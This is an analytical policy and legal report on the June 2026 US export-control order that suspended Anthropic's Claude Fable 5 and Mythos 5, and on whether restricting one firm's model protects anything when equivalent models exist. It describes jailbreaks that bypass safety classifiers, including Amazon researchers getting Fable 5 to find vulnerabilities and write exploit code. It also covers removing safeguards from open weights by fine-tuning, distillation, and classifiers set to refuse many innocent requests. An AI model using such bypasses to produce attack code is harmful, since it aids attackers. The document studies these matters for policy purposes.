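# Restricting one company's AI model or restricting a capability: whether a single-firm control protects anything when equivalent models remain available

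## Background: two ways to restrict a frontier AI model

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model whose abilities match or come close to those of the best current models. Some of these models can now find flaws in software and write code that exploits them, which helps both the people who repair software and the people who attack it. Suppose a government learns that one company's model can help with cyberattacks, and believes that rival companies' models can do much the same. It can order that one company to withdraw its model, or it can write a rule that covers every model with the same ability.

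An order restricting one company's model can be issued quickly, and it takes the model away from everyone who used it, including attackers. But if a rival's model can do the same job, attackers can switch to it. A rule restricting a dangerous capability at every company prevents that switch, at least among companies the government can reach. Such a rule takes more preparation, because someone has to write a test for the capability that officials can apply to models they have never seen.

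A company-specific control is a legal restriction that names one developer or its models and leaves other suppliers unrestricted. The main example is the US Commerce Department's notice to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the government's measures that month as "company-specific actions". Anthropic's other models stayed available, as law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) pointed out to businesses looking for a substitute.

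A capability-wide control restricts every model that meets a stated test of capability, training compute or risk. The US Bureau of Industry and Security issued one in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule controlled exports of certain advanced closed models, regardless of which company had trained them. It applied to models trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Bureau later announced that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the control on 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports.

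Congress has passed no comprehensive statute on AI, which helps explain why officials turn to export law. Without such a statute, Froman argues in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, they have little to work with beyond "ad hoc legal contortions". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most US export controls and can tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose researchers test frontier models and their safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar testing for its government. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, takes a capability-wide approach, enforcing the duties that the AI Act places on all providers of general-purpose models.

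### Weights, access and outputs

"Restricting a model" can mean three different things in practice, and a control aimed at one of them may miss the others entirely.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the model's design, they make up the working model, which anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the cleanest fit for export law because they are the actual technology. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic typically have hosted access, which means they use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the user sends a prompt and gets an answer back without ever seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block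 on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, hosting a model gives people across the border access to its capability without moving the technology there.

A control on weights alone would stop a developer from sending a copy of them abroad, but it would not stop an attacker from using the model through a subscription. Rozenshtein notes that it would also apply to the developer's own foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government.

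A control on hosted access does reach an attacker who uses the model through a subscription, and a provider can carry it out within hours. But it also stops everyone else from using the model for programming, document analysis and drug research. Some people use hosted models indirectly, because businesses build them into their own products through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. Greenberg Traurig warned clients that a foreign employee might be using a restricted model through a sales platform or a coding tool without logging in to the model itself. Lawyers also disagree about whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

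The third possible target is the model's output, such as an explanation of a vulnerability or a working program that exploits it. US export regulations define controlled "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some of what an AI model writes. An output control is in principle the best targeted option because it leaves harmless uses alone, but its effectiveness is limited by how well the provider can recognise a dangerous answer before sending it.

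These targets also overlap. In distillation, a group of users sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The group gains some of the original model's capabilities without access to its weights. Anthropic says foreign laboratories have done this to its models on a large scale, and it now screens for the practice.

All of this assumes that the provider holds the only copy of the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and can then no longer switch the model off. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer and the websites that distribute the files can stop further downloads, but cannot revoke the copies people already have, which they can pass directly to each other. Restricting who may download the weights in the first place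 is also hard, and they cite Meta's LLaMA 1 of March 2023 as a case where limits on users proved difficult to enforce.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can withdraw them afterwards. An order against an open-weight developer can therefore affect future releases but not models already released. Z.AI, a Chinese company that helped produce the framework, publishes open-weight models itself, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

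Two things make this less serious. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and adapt, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to pose most of the misuse risk at the frontier. Many users of open weights also rent them from commercial hosts, who know which models they are running and whom a government could pressure. Neither point helps against a capable group with its own hardware, so the last useful time to act against such a group is before the weights are published. Z.AI took precautions at that stage with its model GLM-5.3. It first had vetted security partners examine the model, then widened access through an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

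### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving certain help. Providers of hosted models use several at once. They train the model to decline dangerous requests and search past traffic for patterns of misuse. They also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation and block requests or answers that look harmful. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the system tells the user and passes the question to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it.

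Defenders and attackers can send identical requests. For example, either might ask a model to "find the security flaws in this code", which is routine work for a software company but could also help an attacker break in. A provider therefore has to choose how cautiously to block requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent. The company calls these extra refusals a safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but annoys more customers.

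A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks only produce harmless answers that the safeguards had blocked as a safety margin. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them, so an attacker can move from task to task without finding a new jailbreak. These categories come from Anthropic, which has an interest in calling any given jailbreak of its own product minor, but they are sound and hard to do without.

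No provider can credibly claim that its model is jailbreak-proof. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that universal ones will probably be found eventually. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, but that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. The realistic aim for a provider is to make jailbreaks slow and expensive, and to detect them in use.

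Because most of these safeguards operate outside the model, a company can sell one model as two products. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with the classifiers on, and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It also planned a version for selected life scientists with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones still on. In the company's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the fallback, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

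"What the model can do" can therefore mean either what the weights are capable of or what a particular customer can get out of the product. A control written around weights treats Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same model, while one written around outputs would treat them as very different for as long as the classifiers keep working.

Open-weight models do not allow this arrangement, because a classifier on the provider's server is not included in the download. The only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the weights, and users can often undo these with a little fine-tuning, or further training. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can be enough and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. Once a skilled team has removed the safeguards and posted the result, people with no skill can download it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global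 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove. The sturdier defence is to keep hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, though a user can still supply the missing information.

### Added risk and equivalent models

Whether a restriction protects anyone depends on what people could do without the restricted model. A model's added risk, often called marginal risk, is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools. Kapoor and colleagues break the estimate into six steps. The analyst first names the threat and the attacker, establishes how much of that harm already happens, and lists existing defences. The analyst then estimates what the model adds, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions plainly. For example, a chatbot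 that recites accurate facts about a dangerous pathogen is less alarming once the analyst finds, in step two, that the same facts are on the internet.

Estimates of this kind become outdated. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. That judgment was reasonable for the models of the time, but it is not evidence about the models of 2026.

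The answer also depends heavily on the baseline, and many arguments about restricting AI companies are about which baseline to use. Suppose attackers cause 10 units of harm a year with ordinary tools, and would cause 50 with either of two new models, A and B, or with both. Withdrawing only A leaves the harm at 50, because the attackers use B. Withdrawing both reduces it to 10. Model A therefore adds no harm if the baseline includes B, but adds 40 units if the baseline includes neither model.

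Both figures are correct, but they apply to different policies. If the government restricts A and leaves B on sale, the relevant figure is zero. If it restricts both, the relevant figure is 40, and A's maker cannot escape the rule by arguing that B is available, since B's maker could make the same argument about A. A similar problem can develop more slowly. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk over successive releases can compound into a large one, even though each release looked acceptable compared with what was already out.

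The zero in the example depends on A and B being interchangeable to the attacker. Two models are equivalent if the same user can do the same harmful task with either one at similar cost and reliability, given the safeguards on each. All parts of this definition matter, but public arguments tend to leave most of them out.

Whether one model can substitute for another depends partly on the task. Spotting a known flaw in a piece of code is much easier than chaining several unknown flaws into a working break-in and then moving through the victim's network, so two models that do equally well at the first task can differ widely at the second. The user also matters, because Tse and colleagues' possible attackers range from ordinary people with off-the-shelf tools to groups with the resources of an AI developer. An open-weight model that needs a rack of specialised chips may be a perfect substitute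 for such a group but unusable for a teenager with a laptop. Cost and reliability matter too. A model that succeeds once in forty tries may suit an attacker who can test the results cheaply in private, but it is of little use to one who has a single chance at a live system before somebody notices.

People comparing models most often leave out safeguards, and counting them can reverse a ranking. In Anthropic's launch tests, which involved no attempts at evasion, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. An attacker without a jailbreak would have got more from a weaker model with no such classifiers. A universal jailbreak would give the attacker something close to Mythos 5, and fewer models would then count as equivalent. A fair comparison would use open-weight models with their safeguards competently removed, since someone will probably do that.

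Comparisons that meet this standard are scarce. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and rival models.

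## The 2026 export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday night it had switched both off for every customer, because the Commerce Department had told it to stop giving foreign nationals access without a licence. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, before any court had ruled on its legality.

### From release to return

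Two people close to Anthropic said officials knew the release was coming. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), one said the company had told the government about its plans several times and heard no objection. The other said in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, that the government had approved the release after working with Anthropic to test Fable 5.

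On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios reported that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials himself, according to media reports cited in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026). It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss those conversations.

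The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1pm Eastern giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. If the official is right, Anthropic almost certainly knew of the problem before that call, though officials may still have told it very little. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

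Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic needed a licence to export either model or release it to a foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which was based on a copy Bloomberg had seen.

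US citizens and lawful permanent residents could in principle have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10pm.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted this result all along and used export law because it was the tool they had. The 1pm call supports that reading. According to Anthropic, officials asked it on that call to take the models down for everyone, including Americans, more than four hours before the letter about foreign nationals arrived.

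Anthropic's senior technical staff went to Washington that weekend, and talks continued almost daily. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials. Amodei stayed in the background, which reduced friction, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

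On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. It only partly restored access for vetted customers, since about 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in the month through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only programme for cyberdefence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

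Fable 5 stayed restricted for another four days. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, which makes sense if the government's main worry was who the users were. The government had a list of Mythos 5's customers, whereas anybody could sign up for Fable 5.

Lutnick announced on 30 June that the department had withdrawn the controls on both models after evaluating "the diversion risks now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored access the next day.

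### The reasons on each side

David Sacks gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on X on 13 June. Sacks co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and used to be the administration's AI czar. He said his account was what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least part of it is second-hand.

According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak of the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction as soon as Anthropic patched the flaw. He rejected Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was minor,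 arguing that anything that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. He also said it was inconsistent for Anthropic to lobby for regulating Mythos as a cyberweapon and then put its consumer product ahead of safety. He wrote that it was wrong to connect the order to Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government.

Lutnick's letter gave a different reason, the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. According to News Times, he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Semafor's sources said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access, but Nolan notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak. Anthropic also blocks its products inside China. In April,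 however, outsiders had reached an earlier restricted version of Mythos using information from a data breach.

An administration official gave Axios a third reason, the model's capability. In the official's view, no rival model passed the bar Mythos had set, and any that did would have to go through the administration before release. An official also said the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

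These reasons call for different remedies. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak with a better classifier and deal with Chinese access by vetting customers more strictly. If the model was too capable for American defences, neither step would be enough, and the government would have to wait for those defences to improve. The jailbreak does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose customers did not need one because their cybersecurity safeguards had already been lifted. The risk of diversion does explain it, because a foreign service could try to get in through one of those customers. The government had complained that one Mythos partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China.

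Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak leading to a harmful result. It argued that if the same standard applied to all frontier developers, they could release almost nothing new. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process based on technical facts.

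Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her and thought the government's response was far out of line with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the real problem was a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

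Sacks was right that Anthropic could fix the bypass, since it did so in less than three weeks. Whether the bypass called for an emergency order depends on how much an attacker would have gained from it before the fix. If Anthropic is right that older models could do the same things, an attacker would have gained very little.

### How an "is informed" letter works

BIS usually restricts an export by publishing a rule that applies to everyone who sells the item. An "is informed" letter, the kind Anthropic received, takes effect immediately, and BIS does not have to publish a draft and wait for comments, as Rozenshtein explains. The letter binds only the recipient, so a competitor can keep exporting the same item unless it gets a letter too.

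The government does not publish these letters. The public learned the exact wording of Anthropic's because Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. Confidentiality makes some sense when the target is a foreign buyer, who might otherwise stock up before the restriction starts. It is harder to justify for a service with millions of users, who all notice when it disappears.

The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letters typically require a licence for dealings with specific buyers and often come before a broader public restriction. In August 2022, for example, the government told Nvidia and AMD by letter that they needed licences to sell their most advanced AI chips to China.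 It had sent similar letters to American makers of chip-making tools. That October, BIS published general rules covering any company's chips above stated performance thresholds.

In the chip cases, the letters were a stopgap. BIS sent them to the main American suppliers, which made it harder for buyers to switch between them, and then wrote a rule for the rest. Anthropic's case differed at both stages. The official quoted by Axios said other models posed no comparable threat, and Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on them. The order ended without a general export rule to replace it.

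BIS's letter to Anthropic simply named two models, but the bureau did have a way to restrict a capability instead. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS identifies which technical features make a model dangerous, it could publish a control under classification 0Y521, a holding category on the export-control list. Developers would then know what level of capability concerned the government, but BIS would have to define the dangerous capability and defend that definition in public.

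### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports, re-exports or transfers of an item that those regulations already cover. To do so, BIS must find an unacceptable risk that the item will serve a "military-intelligence end use" or reach a military-intelligence user in a listed country, such as China, Russia or Venezuela.

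The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It authorises the department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The most obvious objection is that § 744.22 concerns only a few countries, but Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals from every country. A Canadian programmer needed a licence just as a Chinese intelligence officer did. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models would make possible.

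The department has a partial answer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities are a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. An intelligence service could use a front company in a friendly country, so a licence requirement limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade. But this risk is a better argument for checking customers than for suspecting every foreigner, and Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

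Section 4817 looks like a better basis for a broad order because it concerns the importance of a technology rather than who uses it. But it creates a procedural problem. Four members of the House of Representatives asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public-notice process that they read the Act as requiring before officials identify a technology as emerging.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. According to S&P Global (2026), he explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not necessarily consult them in the same way about "is informed" letters. That fairly describes how the letters work under § 744.22, but it doesn't explain how the department identified Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as emerging technologies,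 which is a separate step. The word "interim" in § 4817 helps the government, since a temporary control would be of little use if it had to wait months for public comment. But if that is enough to avoid the process, the department could restrict almost any new technology first and justify it later.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Both provisions apply to exports, re-exports and transfers, so the department also needed to treat access to a model as one of these. Lutnick's letter covered both sending the model out of the United States and deemed exports. A deemed export happens when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. The law treats this as an export to that person's country, so an American engineer who shows controlled designs to a French colleague in Ohio has exported them to France.

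Critics doubt that subscribers have received an export, because they never receive the weights or the source code. These critics can cite the government's own advisory opinions, issued by BIS in 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied on these opinions for years and BIS still has them on its website.

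Harvard Law Review also finds support for the critics in a 2016 BIS rule. BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release either, because neither reveals the technology itself.

The government could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic itself has complained. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which humans can read, and convert it into object code, which the computer runs. A skilled person can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. By the same reasoning, a chatbot subscription should not count as a controlled release just because users could distill the model.

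The comparison between distillation and reverse engineering is good but not decisive, because distillation may be much easier, and the people doing it want the model's abilities more than its exact weights. But this would be an argument for changing the regulations, and it would apply to every developer with a model worth copying.

Congress has also been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled technology. The House passed it in January 2026. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority today. Their reading is reasonable, although legislators sometimes pass laws to settle doubt about a power an agency may already have.

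Another theory avoids the problem by treating each answer, which the user does receive, as the export. It relies on Rozenshtein's reading that some outputs count as controlled technology. But Lutnick named the models themselves in his letter and did not specify which controlled items their answers would help anyone develop. The letter also applied to every request, including the great majority that have nothing to do with hacking.

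On 15 June, before the text of the letter was public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", in contrast to the Pentagon's earlier action against Anthropic, which he considered legally dubious. His view depended on what the order covered. He was least sure about remote use, writing that it was "far from clear" that this was an export. He also wrote that to justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. Bloomberg published the letter the next day, and it contained the broad version he had thought hardest to defend, so his position is closer to the critics' than "facially plausible" suggests.

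The order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights and weakest for ordinary subscribers. But the Amazon report concerned what a subscriber could do. When Lutnick first relaxed the order, he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, at least for Mythos 5, but kept the restriction on Fable 5's subscribers.

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic might be able to rely on § 734.7, which exempts widely disseminated software from the regulations. This argument is in tension with the main objection, because if subscribers never receive the software, Anthropic has hardly disseminated it. A litigant can make both arguments in the alternative, but the one about access is stronger.

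Sanctions law might not have served the government better. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so the Act can cover services as well as goods. But the Act forbids controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

### The conditions of release

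The terms of the settlement come from Lutnick's letter of 30 June and Anthropic's announcement of the same day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes the letter. The law firm represented a customer suing over the order, so it had reason to be critical. Anthropic's announcement is more detailed and mixes promises about the company's own conduct with proposals for the whole industry.

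| Measure | Where it appears | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for current and future releases | Lutnick's letter | Anthropic |
| A new classifier against the bypass that Amazon reported | Anthropic's announcement | Anthropic |
| Expanded early access for government testers to models and safeguards | Anthropic's announcement | Anthropic |
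| Prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and threat reports before publication | Anthropic's announcement | Anthropic |
| Staff and computing power for joint research with the government | Anthropic's announcement | Anthropic |
| A common scale for the severity of jailbreaks | Anthropic's announcement | Any developer that joins |
| A shared security and evaluation standard | Anthropic's announcement | Frontier developers, voluntarily |

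Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more innocent requests during routine programming. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own experts had a high opinion of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the order.

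The scale for scoring jailbreaks is the most developed of the industry proposals. Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. The first criterion measures added risk, and according to Anthropic's account of its own tests, the jailbreak in the Amazon report would have scored low on it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a criterion, but added risk is also the right thing to assess before withdrawing a single model.

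None of these proposals bound any other developer on 30 June. Anthropic asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers, but Lutnick's conditions applied only to Anthropic. He also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments are not public.

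The government also kept some influence over releases that no longer needed a licence. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it said it was still coordinating with officials on extending Mythos 5 to more of its American and international partners. Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary testing scheme, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. President Trump had set up that scheme in an executive order on 2 June, which expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models.

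### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, and it had been using Fable 5 to build its product. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The company argued that it could never regain the competitive position it lost during a suspension. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary order blocking its enforcement. Anthropic took no part in the suit.

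Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also made the argument about informational materials. In Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked, "Who's to say they can't do this any other time against another company."

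Legion voluntarily dropped its suit after the government lifted the order, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The court therefore did not rule on whether hosted access is an export or whether a letter under § 744.22 can apply worldwide. The department can rely on the same theory again, and a future recipient will have to contest it from the beginning. Short orders are hard to challenge because the government can lift them before a judge decides.

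Congress did not get much further. On 18 June two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what the factual basis was for the military-intelligence risk, who had carried out the technical evaluations, when officials first told Anthropic about their concerns, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and whether other developers had received similar letters.

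The department does not appear to have published a written reply. The closest thing to one is Kessler's testimony at a July budget hearing. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House, but insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this kind of assessment was CAISI's job.

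Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with the dates. Amazon called on Thursday evening, and Lutnick's letter arrived before six on Friday. If the government evaluated the Amazon report in between, it did so in less than a day. If Kessler meant an evaluation from before the release, officials already knew about the risk and, on Anthropic's account, raised no objection until Amazon called.

The four members had also asked whether the capability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether unrestricted models had it, and whether the department had tested all the models against the same standard. S&P Global's report of the hearing contains no answer from Kessler to these questions.

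## Whether other models had the restricted capability

On the day the order ended, Anthropic published its own test of whether unrestricted models could do the same things as Fable 5. British and American government testers have also compared models from several developers, though not on the task that started the dispute.

### Anthropic's reproduction test

Anthropic gave other models the two tasks from the Amazon report, finding the vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit one of them. It says many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could also write the exploit demonstration. It named those three, GPT-5.4 and four more Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7).

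Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so if Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit, the exploit was not hard to write. Kimi K2.7 matters because the Commerce Department has no practical way to switch off a Chinese company's model.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described the Fable 5 bypass as essentially a request to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws in it. It said other public models found the same flaws without a bypass. Fable 5 needed one because of its wide safety margin.

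However, Anthropic's published account doesn't give the prompts, number of attempts or success rates, and it doesn't name the vulnerabilities. A model that Anthropic says "could" find them may have succeeded every time or once in fifty tries. Because Fable 5 had already found the flaws, Anthropic also knew which code to show the other models and which answers to count as correct. Finding a flaw in a file that you know contains one is much easier than finding it somewhere in a large program. The comparison is fair if every model got the same codebase and instruction, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

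Anthropic was also the company under restriction, so it had a strong reason to want this result. But a false claim would have been risky, because Amazon and the government both knew what was in the report and could have tried the task on GPT-5.5 themselves.

No independent laboratory appears to have published a repeat of the test. CAISI examined Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic's description of that work mentions no comparison with other models. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who criticised the order, based her view on reading the Amazon report. On 26 June the think tank CNAS (2026) still called the severity of the flaw contested. It also wrote that officials had received reports of researchers at several other companies jailbreaking the model. Anthropic's test covers only the one jailbreak it believed the government had received, so the results would not apply to any worse one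 that officials had seen from another company.

### Two readings of the order

Anthropic called the Amazon output routine, and wrote in the same announcement that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so an official could accept the whole reproduction test and still worry about Fable 5.

On a narrow reading of the order, officials were responding to what Fable 5 actually produced for Amazon. On the available evidence, other models could produce the same output, so an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could get this kind of output from GPT-5.5 the same evening.

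On a broad reading, officials took the Amazon bypass as a warning that Fable 5's safeguards might later fail more badly. If so, the right comparison is between Mythos 5 and the best model an attacker could use instead. The administration and Anthropic agreed more about how rivals compared than their public argument suggested. An administration official told Axios that no rival had passed the bar Mythos had set, and Anthropic was saying much the same.

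*Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with the organiser of the open letter against the order, a former chief security officer at Facebook who now works at an AI security start-up. Stamos thought Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs, but not uniquely good at it. It beat other models by a lot in some evaluations and by a little in others, and he thought it was especially good at writing working exploits. He also thought that the available evaluations were not very good, and that Anthropic had partly brought the situation on itself by playing up the model.

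Even if Mythos 5 was well ahead, the wide reading also depends on a jailbreak that reaches the abilities other models lack. Fable 5's expected added harm is roughly the chance that someone finds such a jailbreak, multiplied by the difference between the harm possible with Mythos 5 and the harm possible with the best alternative. For example, if the chance is one in ten and the difference is 20 units of harm a year, the expected added harm is 2 units a year. It falls to zero if a rival model is just as good or if nobody can find the jailbreak.

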